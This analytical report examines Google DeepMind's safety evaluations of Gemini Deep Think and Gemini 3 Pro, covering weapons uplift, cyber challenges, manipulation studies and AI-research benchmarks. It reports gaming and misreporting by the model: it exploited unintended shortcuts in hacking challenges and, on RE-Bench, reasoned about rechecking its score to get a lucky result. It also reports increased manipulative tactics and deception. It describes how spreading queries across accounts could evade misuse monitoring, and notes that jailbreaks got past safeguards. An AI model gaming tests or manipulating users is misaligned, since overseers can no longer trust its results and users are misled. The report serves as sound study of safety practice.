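Google DeepMind decided that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold. It found that the model provided uplift at some stages of some routes to an attack, but that there were gaps in the information at others. In its results table, it wrote that it needed more evaluation to decide whether the model had reached the CCL. It withheld the details of the attack scenarios to avoid helping anyone misuse them, and noted that a real attack would also require specialised skills and restricted tools and materials.

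Google DeepMind had not found that the model reached the CCL, but the alert is easy to mistake for such a finding. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* told readers that the model could "significantly aid low-resourced actors" in developing weapons of mass destruction, which is close to the CCL's definition.

Google's launch announcement did not help readers distinguish an alert from a CCL. It mentioned "planned mitigations for critical capability levels" and referred readers to the model card for details, but said nothing about weapons.

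### The safeguards

Google DeepMind planned its safeguards around the hardest steps in each attack scenario. It reasoned that making a weapon takes a long time and an attacker would need to consult the model repeatedly, giving the company many chances to notice.

The first layer was a set of measures, in both the model and the system around it, to prevent answers that would materially help with an attack. The company could update these measures quickly when it discovered a new kind of misuse. Limits on the number of prompts slowed attempts to extract information piece by piece.

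The second layer was monitoring. An automated system flagged possible misuse, and people, including CBRN specialists, then read the flagged conversations. Because this happened after the model had answered, the checks could be slower and more thorough than a live filter. But they could not undo an answer already given, so they depended on the attacker needing more than one.

That is a reasonable bet if the attacker keeps asking dangerous questions from the same account. If each question had a 5% chance of being noticed, for example, an attacker who asked 50 would have about a 92% chance of triggering at least one review. Repeated questions help detection less if the attacker spreads them over several accounts or disguises them so well that the monitor misses them all for the same reason.

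Google could disable a user's account in serious cases that reviewers had confirmed. Red teams kept testing the whole system with jailbreaks tailored to a single question and with "universal" ones that work on many. Google DeepMind did not publish how often the jailbreaks succeeded or what share of misuse the monitoring caught.

Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests. The model scored 9.9% below Gemini 2.5 Pro on an automated test of following instructions safely, and the company attributed such declines to excessive refusals. It did not say whether the CBRN safeguards were responsible.

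Google DeepMind protected the model's weights with security that already matched level 2 of RAND's five-level scale, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in a report on securing AI models. *Security*, a presentation published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 against a nation state that has made the company a priority target. The speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, so the CBRN alert did not require Google to exceed the industry norm.

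Version 2.0 of the framework recommended level 2 on the grounds that low-resourced attackers were unlikely to be able to steal the weights, though it acknowledged that a leak could be "highly damaging". But a skilled group could steal the model and publish it, and anyone could then remove its safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major AI releases, judged level 2 insufficient in *AI 128 Four Hours Until Probably Not the Apocalypse*.

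### The unpublished safety case

Google DeepMind argued in an internal safety case that all these measures were enough, based on the safeguards and the red-team results. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before the launch. The framework required a safety case only for models at a CCL. Google DeepMind made the cautious choice to prepare one for Deep Think without having decided whether the model was at that level.

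The release decision depended mainly on the safety case, because Google DeepMind could no longer say that the model lacked the dangerous ability and so had to show that customers could not use it. But the company published only the safety case's conclusion, that the safeguards "address the risks we have identified". Outsiders could not see how much remaining risk the council had accepted, what evidence would have changed its decision, or whether anyone outside the company had checked the argument.

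Keeping parts of such a document secret is reasonable, because a list of the attack steps that the safeguards focus on would help an attacker. But the company could, for example, have published the proportion of jailbreak attempts that failed, without revealing any of the attempts.

### Weak tests and the case for precaution

Ho and Berg looked at the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They estimated that multiple-choice and similar automatically graded questions made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's tests, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. They also found that companies published so little about their other tests that readers mostly had to take the results on trust. Some of the missing information, such as the range of possible scores, would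 not have helped an attacker.

Google DeepMind's red-teaming of Deep Think addressed part of this criticism. The company based the alert mainly on expert judgement about whole scenarios instead of quiz scores. It disclosed how many experts took part but published none of their estimates.

The deeper objection is that written tests leave out the physical work. Sceptics argue that laboratory skill comes from practice and that no chatbot can supply it. They also argue that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. None of the tests in the Deep Think card involved laboratory work, so the uplift that the experts estimated might disappear when a novice tried to carry out the work in a laboratory.

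Ho and Berg took these points seriously but did not find them conclusive. Expert virologists do not seem to consider manual skill a much bigger obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Laboratory trials may also overstate the danger, because participants are given equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, or understate it, because volunteers have less time and determination than someone planning an attack.

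Ho and Berg concluded that precaution made sense despite the weak evidence. Anthropic had faced a similar problem in May 2025, when it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections against weapons misuse. It applied them provisionally, which Ho and Berg considered largely justified. The same reasoning supports what Google did in August. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and frustrate some scientists with legitimate questions, whereas missing safeguards could contribute to many deaths.

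This argument supports the safeguards more clearly than it supports the release. A stricter precaution would have been to hold Deep Think back until Google had finished its study. Mowshowitz objected to a similar shortcut in the tests for deceptive behaviour, which were also incomplete at launch, and wanted companies always to finish testing first. However, he did not think this model was a major leap beyond the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he would have been surprised if it had posed a new danger. If he was right, a delay would have achieved little beyond keeping up the practice of finishing tests before release. Google also reduced the risk by limiting the release to paying subscribers and capping their daily use.

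The weakness of the tests matters even more when a company wants to withdraw a warning. Imperfect evidence can support a modest claim like "We cannot rule it out," but to say confidently that a model falls short of the CCL, a company needs tests that would have detected the ability if it were there.

### The later all-clear

Google DeepMind made that stronger claim in November 2025, in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. The report said the company had at first been unable to rule out the CCL for Deep Think. The alert still stood, but "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met".

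This may well be correct. The red-teamers had found uplift only at some stages, and the outside testers had seen the kind of errors that would defeat an amateur. More work on the bottlenecks could have shown that the model did not help enough where it mattered most. But the statement gives no date, method or results for the analysis, and does not identify who carried it out. The word "confirmed" is also odd, because the company had not reached a verdict in August.

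Google DeepMind also did not say which definition of the CBRN level it had used. It had rewritten that definition in September, between the alert and the all-clear. Google DeepMind introduced the updated framework only when it turned to Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that it judged Deep Think by the old definition. The same report mentions preliminary results from a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but does not link them to the decision on Deep Think.

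Mowshowitz was suspicious of the sequence. In *Gemini 3*, his review of the November report, he complained that the company had recalibrated its threshold after an alert and withheld the results of the laboratory trial. He thought it was relying on models to lack tacit knowledge and had no good plan for noticing when they acquired it. He also suggested that Google had decided a model was basically fine unless it could supply "consistent and verified details". Google DeepMind had already used that phrase in the August card to explain why earlier models fell short of the CCL. The recalibration casts more doubt on the comparison between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro than on the verdict on Deep Think. The company has published no analysis to support that verdict.

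## Gemini 3 Pro: weapons and cyber findings

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published its first stand-alone FSF report the same month. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached a CCL in any domain. Gemini 3 Pro did cross the cyber alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had in the spring. But it stayed below the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, which Deep Think had crossed in August, despite scoring higher than Deep Think on some biology tests.

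Because Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL, Google DeepMind treated its release as an acceptable risk under version 3.0 of the framework. It mentioned no safety case like the one for Deep Think, though it kept safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse in place.

### The rewritten weapons level

Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro by the CBRN definition it had introduced in September, less than eight weeks after the Deep Think alert.

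| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with few resources | People with low to medium resources |
| What the model provides | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in "reference scenarios", which are attack paths that the company studies |
| Result | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
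| Comparison | No generative AI | No generative AI |
| Recommended security | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 |

The main change is from ability to expected harm, which is an average over everything that might happen. Google DeepMind has not published a formula, but for a single scenario the usual calculation would be:

Added expected harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm from a successful attack

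The old definition dealt mainly with the middle term. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.2% to 0.6%, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The model would add 400 expected deaths if ten novices tried, but only 40 if one did. The model is equally capable in both cases, but a company using the new definition could reach different verdicts.

The new wording can also make the level easier to reach. A trained group with some money might have a 10% chance of success alone and a 15% chance with the model. The relative improvement is much smaller than the novice's, but the increase is five percentage points instead of 0.4, which adds 12.5 times as much expected harm per attempt. Version 2.0 excluded such groups if they had more than a few resources, while version 3.0 includes them.

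The new level is harder for outsiders to check than the old one, not simply laxer. Whether a model reaches it depends on how often people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, as well as on what the model can do. Google DeepMind has not published its estimates for any scenario.

### Higher scores but no alert

Gemini 3 Pro made statistically significant gains over Deep Think, the previous best Gemini model, on LAB-Bench, the set of general biology questions. Google DeepMind highlighted the improvement on questions about cloning, which here means assembling pieces of DNA. It found no statistically significant change on SecureBio's test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Deep Think set off an alert and Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though Gemini 3 Pro did better on the first test and about as well on the second.

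These scores alone do not contradict the verdict. The Deep Think alert had relied mainly on expert red-teaming and little on multiple-choice questions. In addition, the gains were on LAB-Bench, which Ho and Berg had considered much less informative than the virology test.

The red-teaming results are harder to reconcile. In August, experts estimated that Deep Think gave "substantial uplift" for some parts of an attack. In November, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro offered "minimal uplift" for all four types of weapon.

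Google DeepMind explained the missing alert by saying that the updated framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It said that it now assesses the harm a model might add in the world more directly, whereas it had previously focused on the model's capability in isolation. There is a good case for this change. If the threshold depends on technical knowledge, a model can trigger an alert by explaining a procedure well, even if nobody could carry out the procedure from the explanation. Staff may also stop taking alerts seriously if safe models keep triggering them.

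In his review, Mowshowitz objected that Google DeepMind changed the measure soon after a model had failed to stay below it. He also asked Gemini 3 about the decision, which it called "scientifically defensible but structurally risky". A model's opinion of its own safety test is not evidence, but Mowshowitz agreed with the general point. He doubted that practical laboratory knowledge would appear gradually enough for Google's tests to catch it, though he did not believe that Gemini 3 itself posed a severe risk.

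The model, the tests and the threshold all changed between August and November, and any of these changes could explain the missing alert. Deep Think spends longer on each problem than Gemini 3 Pro, which may make it more useful to an attacker. In August, experts estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. In November, they tried to get help from the model that was not available on the web.

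Google DeepMind did not publish a result for Deep Think on the new assessment or say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old threshold. Either could have narrowed down the explanations. Readers who accept its argument for changing the measure still can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro is less useful to an attacker than Deep Think was.

### What the experts found

Google DeepMind widened its own expert testing for Gemini 3 Pro. When it assessed Gemini 2.5, it left open-ended questions about chemistry to outside testers, but its red-teaming now covered all four types of weapon. It also added fixed series of follow-up questions, which partly address a weakness of the earlier single questions, each of which dealt with one short step.

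The answers to the open-ended questions were generally accurate in every domain, but they added little to what is already on the web and consistently lacked the detail that someone with low to medium resources would need to act on them. The uplift that experts found was mostly time saved. The red-teaming and the outside tests produced more specific results.

| Domain | Google DeepMind's red-teaming | Outside testers |
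|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Quick summaries of public information saved time, but answers lacked practical detail and correct sequences of steps | Possible time savings for technically trained users, but little help for others, and sometimes a hindrance |
| Radiological | Same as biological and chemical | "Moderate" potential for misuse, with answers too incomplete and impractical to give significant uplift |
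| Nuclear | Answers were generally accurate and practical, but contained little that the web does not | Same as radiological |

The outside testers' "moderate" rating for radiological and nuclear misuse was the second-lowest of four (minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic). Google DeepMind called the rating consistent with its own finding of minimal uplift. Both can be true if the rating reflects how much harm someone could do with the model's answers and the uplift reflects how much those answers add to a web search. But the company did not explain what separates the ratings or how close the model came to "significant".

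The comparison with the web matters most for nuclear weapons. The red-teamers found the model's answers inadequate in the other domains, but its nuclear answers were accurate and practical, so the finding of minimal uplift there depends on the same information being available elsewhere. That availability would be weak evidence of minimal uplift if the information were scattered across many technical sources and the model brought it together for someone who could not have found it. Google DeepMind counts such help as saving time.

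Under the new definition, time savings deserve more attention than they got. The outside testers found that technically trained users saved time, and some of these users could belong to the medium-resourced groups that version 3.0 added. A group that finishes a stage in half the time can make more attempts before it runs out of money or the police discover it. Google DeepMind considered the savings too small to add harm on a severe scale. That may be right, but it published no estimate of how much time users saved.

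### The laboratory trial

These tests all assess written answers, but an attacker would also have to do physical work. Google DeepMind acknowledged this gap and said it had considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. In the trial, novices did laboratory work with or without help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind called the results "a useful signal" but did not say what they were.

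Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the full results three months later in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. This is the trial that Google DeepMind cited, since the organisation, funder and models all match. The researchers' organisation, the research nonprofit Active Site, used to be called Panoplia Laboratories, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, helped to fund the work, and participants used Gemini 2.5 models.

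The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests. Gemini 2.5 models produced about a third of the AI-generated text.

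Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, between June and August 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Each task had a goal but no instructions, so they had to work out a procedure and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The researchers used three core tasks to represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. They used only harmless materials. The success rates in this table combine their figures with those in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial.

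| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2% (4 people)** | **6.6% (5 people)** |

The researchers chose success at all three core tasks as their main measure before the trial began, and found no significant difference between the groups (P = 0.759). The difference in success at growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance in the full sample (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the difference was significant, with 80% of those using AI succeeding, compared with 63% of those without it. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

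After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely effect is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a slight disadvantage. More people in the AI group than in the comparison group reached each of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, except the final step of assembling DNA.

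#### How far the trial supports the verdict

The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect on the main measure. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only about 6% of participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

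The set-up also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. But they could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, which a model might have used to spot a problem with an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers warned against using their results to estimate the worst that the best models could do.

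The trial had two further gaps for Google DeepMind's purposes. The results do not separate Gemini from the other companies' models, and the researchers' list of models added during the trial does not include Deep Think, which came out in the final month. The trial is therefore indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro and even weaker evidence about the model that had set off the alert.

The trial did help with a question that had divided the experts in August: how likely an attacker would be to succeed without AI. METR considers measuring novices' unaided ability one of the trial's main contributions, and says the results led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. A low starting point matters for expected harm because, if very few novices can do the work unaided, even doubling their chances leaves most of them failing.

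The detailed results are less reassuring about future models. Growing cells depends on practical skills that people usually learn from a mentor, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. They did much worse at assembling DNA, which required them to analyse sequences and choose the right fragments and reagents. The models often got these steps wrong. In this trial, lack of knowledge was at least as much of an obstacle as lack of manual skill.

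Google DeepMind relied on a trial of older models, even though Gemini 3 Pro's notable gain on LAB-Bench was on questions about cloning, the same kind of work the trial tested. The trial suggests that success on a written test might not carry over to the laboratory. But the novices in 2025 had trouble partly because their models made mistakes that a model with better cloning knowledge might avoid.

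A new trial for Gemini 3 Pro would not have been practical before its release. METR says the existing trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while AI companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release still give broadly correct results. This would work best for models that stay on a company's own servers, as Gemini does, because the company can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem.

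### Eleven of 12 hard hacking challenges

The cyber results show a much clearer advance. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the key skills benchmark, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 models.

Some of the improvement may have come from changes to the test setup rather than the model. Only Gemini 3 Pro could search the web during the challenges, and it had better tools for handling long files and Windows systems. It could also take more than the 40 steps per attempt allowed to earlier models. Google DeepMind said that a larger number of attempts had helped too, but its own figures do not support this for the comparison with the earlier score of six out of 12. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash.

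The company accepted that these differences ruled out a strict comparison. It said it prioritized measuring its newest models accurately over keeping the test the same, because older models are further from the CCLs. This is the right choice for a safety test, since a real attacker would also have a web browser. But readers cannot tell how much of the gain from six to 11 came from better tools.

In two of the 11 successes, Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut. Google DeepMind's experts read the records of these attempts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved both without them. The company counted both as successes to be cautious. Excluding these two successes, the score would be nine out of 12, still well above the previous best.

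Mowshowitz found the shortcuts more troubling than ordinary successes because the model had in effect hacked the test itself. His concern is reasonable, since real attackers also look for ways in that a system's designers overlooked. But he overstates the evidence when he writes that Google confirmed the model could have solved the challenges without the shortcuts. Google reported this only as its experts' judgement, and did not say that it had fixed the two challenges and rerun them.

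### Why zero out of 13 decided the verdict

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, so the benchmark could no longer show that a model was safely below the CCL. A model only slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro and a model that could disable a power grid might both score 12. Google DeepMind therefore used its second, more realistic set of 13 challenges.

Each new challenge simulates a complete attack. The model might have to study a target, exploit a weakness to get in, map the network and then exploit another weakness to reach its goal. With these challenges, the company's testing covers all seven representative types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues had chosen. Gemini 3 Pro did not complete any of the new challenges from start to finish.

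Google DeepMind based its verdict on this result because the CCL concerns high-impact attacks, which require an attacker to link many steps together. In version 3.0, the company had replaced the threshold of a tenfold cut in an attack's cost with "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. A model that is skilled at separate tasks might not provide that uplift if it can't connect them.

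The result is strong evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks alone. A model with a 50% chance of completing each stage of a four-stage attack would finish the whole attack in about 6% of attempts. If it had 75 attempts, as Gemini 3 Pro did on the older challenges, it would almost certainly succeed at least once, which is enough to pass a challenge. Failing all 13 challenges under such a lenient rule suggests that Gemini 3 Pro was far from reliable.

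The new test is weaker evidence about uplift, because an attacker can work with the model. If the four stages took equal effort and the model always completed three of them but never the other, it would score zero on the new test but save three quarters of the work for a person who could do the remaining stage. The new test would have suited the cyber autonomy level in version 2.0 of the framework, but Google DeepMind dropped that level in version 3.0 and kept only the uplift level.

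Google DeepMind could have addressed this by reporting how far the model got on the new challenges, as Phuong's team did with milestones in 2024, but it gave no such breakdown. It described the results as preliminary and said it hoped to publish more later.

The outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at certain tasks, including basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), which suggests some uplift. It did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity team considered these findings consistent with its own results, but the company did not publish how long the tasks took or say how much of an attack they would make up.

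Mowshowitz was sceptical of the verdict because the model had nearly passed the old test and the company then cleared it with a new one that outsiders could not see. Partly because of recent Anthropic reports about cyberattacks, he thought that Gemini 3 probably gave attackers substantial uplift and that Google was playing this down. Part of his complaint is fair, since the deciding evidence is one number from an unpublished test. However, Google DeepMind handled the change of test better here than for weapons. It reported the score on the old challenges, kept the alert in force and explained what the new challenges added.

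"Not reached" is still a plausible verdict, because complete attacks on well-defended organisations involve a lot of work that Gemini 3 Pro evidently could not do by itself. But it is unclear how far below the threshold the model was, and the company's confidence depends on its experts' view of how much the model would help a person who could do the rest.

### Safeguards without a critical level

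Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro with safeguards for both weapons and cybersecurity, although it had not found that the model reached a critical capability level (CCL) in either domain or the alert threshold for weapons. It trained the model to refuse requests when an answer would help with an attack "in a concrete way", and to respond when the answer is general or easy to find in a textbook. In cybersecurity, the model may analyse publicly known weaknesses and discuss defensive programming. It may also answer general questions about attack techniques if they do not concern a specific target and the answer gives little uplift.

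The company said the cyber safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed". Internal and external red teams tested the safeguards with jailbreaks, but the company did not publish how often the jailbreaks succeeded. Mowshowitz said that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny got past the safeguards right away, as happens with every major release. He also quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who reported that Gemini was worse than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at resisting jailbreaks and withholding help with biological weapons.

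Google DeepMind based its case for releasing Gemini 3 Pro on the claim that the model lacked dangerous abilities. A company can tolerate weak safeguards if that is true, so an error in the capability tests would have been more serious than one for Deep Think, which had a safety case and a small group of paying users. Gemini 3 Pro's outlets included the Gemini app, which had more than 650 million monthly users.

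## Gemini 3 Pro: manipulation, AI research and misalignment

Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, for the ability to speed up or automate AI research, and for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It reported no alerts in these areas, but it had less experience with them than with weapons and hacking. The manipulation level was two months old, and the company called its misalignment tests exploratory.

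Testers found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor and was prone to deception in some circumstances. Google DeepMind's "not reached" verdicts therefore depend on evidence that the model was not good enough at manipulation or deception to cause severe harm.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. The change must happen through people's interactions with the model, so leaflets that a propagandist wrote with Gemini would not count, even if they did real damage. The definition refers to "identified" contexts, but Google DeepMind did not list them.

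*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Google DeepMind and Google, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The team treats an attempt at manipulation as a harm in itself, even if it fails, and considers any damaging change in belief or behaviour separately.

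Google DeepMind measured both propensity, which is how often a model tries manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much people change after talking to it. The company based its verdict mainly on efficacy because the CCL concerns someone misusing the model to change what people think and do.

An automated system measured propensity by checking the model's conversations for manipulative tactics. Some conversations were with people, and others were simulated, with a second chatbot playing a user who had a decision to make. In some simulations, Gemini was told only to help the user decide. In others, it was told to persuade the user to adopt a particular position and could choose from a set of manipulative tactics.

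To measure efficacy, the company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. Of these, 421 chatted with a model that had instructions to persuade them and the same optional tactics. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Participants rated the direction and strength of their opinion before and after, and the researchers recorded whether they were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition. The flashcard group gives an idea of how far people move after only reading arguments. Some of the 2024 persuasion tests had no comparison group.

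### Reading the odds ratio

Google DeepMind compared the two groups using an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. Suppose 20 of 100 people adopt a position after reading the flashcards, and 40 of 100 do after talking to the chatbot. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, for the flashcards and 40/60, or 0.67, for the chatbot. Dividing the chatbot's odds by the flashcards' gives an odds ratio of 2.7, although the chatbot persuaded only twice as many people. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot made no difference.

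Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio was 3.6, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The size of the effect behind that number depends on how many people the flashcards persuade, as these invented cases show:

| Persuaded by flashcards | Persuaded by a chatbot with an odds ratio of 3.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 5 points |
| 20% | 47% | 27 points |
| 50% | 78% | 28 points |

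Both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures. The study found no significant difference between the two models. Google DeepMind wrote that the results "did not near alert thresholds", but it did not publish the thresholds.

A study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement from one model to the next. It is unclear whether each model had its own 421 participants or the two models shared them. Even with 421 participants per model, if the older model changed 40% of participants' minds and the newer one 45%, the study would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

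In the propensity tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade the user and when told only to help the user decide. The increase in the second setting is more troubling because that setting is closer to how ordinary customers use a chatbot. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that the extra tactics made the model more effective.

The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues partly supports this reading. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. One group talked to a model that was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was not told to use these tactics and was ordered not to deceive. In the policy conversations, the first model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics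 in 30.3% of its responses, and the second did so in 8.8%. Yet the two were about equally good at changing people's views on policy.

Other results were less reassuring. The instructions raised the model's success on one measure of belief in the investment task and one in the health task. In the policy conversations, people's views changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt and more when it vilified other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when a person was already resisting.

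### What volunteers can show about severe harm

The experiments could overstate the danger. Researchers cannot ethically cause the severe harm that the CCL describes, so they have to use small stakes. In the British policy task of the larger study, people believed they could give up some or all of a £3 bonus. Someone with £3 at stake may be persuaded more easily than someone deciding how to vote or where to put their savings. Participants also heard only one side of the argument, while voters in a real campaign would hear several.

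The experiments also leave out much of what could make AI manipulation dangerous. Participants had one text conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the researchers measured their opinions straight afterwards. A companion app might have months of conversations with a lonely person and detailed knowledge of their fears. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, romance, voice or highly personalised tactics aimed at vulnerable people. An average effect can also look mild when most people are unaffected and a few are badly harmed.

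Results from one group of people may not apply to others. The larger study found significant differences between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a trial with British volunteers is weak evidence of how the model would affect people in India. Gemini 3 Pro was also much more effective in the investment task than in the health task, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the flashcards did.

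Small effects are also hard to detect in experiments, though they could matter across many users. If a chatbot changed the votes of 2% of the people who discussed an election with it, an experiment with 1,000 volunteers would have to distinguish 20 changed votes from ordinary changes of mind. Among five million users, the same effect would change 100,000 votes. The harm would depend on how many people discussed an election with a model following someone else's secret instructions, which persuasion studies don't measure.

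Another problem is that the efficacy measure counts everyone who changed their mind, including people persuaded by a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. The studies are best suited to comparing models, since a sharp rise in the odds ratio under the same conditions would be a useful warning. They are much weaker support for the claim that a given odds ratio is safe, because that depends on where Google DeepMind's staff chose to set the threshold.

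If the company has set the threshold too high, it matters more whether the model will help people who want to manipulate others. Google DeepMind's outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. By contrast, Kowal, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, without a jailbreak. Their topics included radicalisation and child sexual abuse, on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied.

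The tests may have measured different things, since a model can avoid volunteering extremist material and still argue for it on request. Kowal and colleagues counted attempts to persuade, not people persuaded, so their result doesn't contradict the verdict on the CCL. But the result suggests that the model's training to refuse would have offered little protection if that verdict was wrong.

### Two levels for AI research

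Google DeepMind has several reasons to worry about AI that does AI research. Progress could outrun the institutions that are supposed to oversee it, and power could concentrate in the hands of whoever automates first. Malicious groups could find it easier to build dangerous systems. A developer could also come to rely on a model that subtly undermines its work. The company tracks two abilities that could lead to these outcomes:

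- Automation: the model can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.
- Acceleration: people have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than it was historically.

Google DeepMind's own evidence on both levels came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems it had also used to test Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think. Wijk and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024. It has seven tasks, such as making a training program run faster. Google DeepMind left out two that need internet access, and gave security as the reason when it tested Deep Think.

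The benchmark puts every task on the same scale. A score of 0 matches the poor but working solution that the model receives at the start, and 1 matches a good solution written by a human expert:

Score = (model's result − starting result) ÷ (expert's result − starting result)

If the starting solution earns 20 points and the expert's earns 60, a model that earns 50 points scores 0.75, and one that earns 80 scores 1.5.

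### Sixteen attempts and the best one counts

Each model is allowed 32 hours per task, which Google DeepMind divided into 16 two-hour attempts. The company counts only the best attempt, reasoning that a developer could run the model 16 times and keep the best solution. A single set of 16 might be unusually lucky or unlucky, so the company ran each task 24 times. It then drew many random samples of 16 from the 24 results and recorded the highest score from each. The spread of these highest scores gives the margin of error.

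For example, suppose a hypothetical model scores 0.6 in 23 of its 24 runs and 1.4 in the other. In the usual version of this method, each result goes back into the pool after it is drawn, so about 49% of the samples contain the 1.4. The average of each sample's highest score is then about 1.0, and the model appears to equal a human expert even though it fell well short in 23 runs.

Luck can raise scores under this method, as it can with repeated attempts in the hacking challenges. In one RE-Bench run, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that it had time to check its score once more "to perhaps get a lucky low validation loss", meaning a better result by chance. Google DeepMind listed this as an example of reward hacking, which is pursuing a score in ways the task's designers did not intend.

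| Model | Average RE-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.04 |

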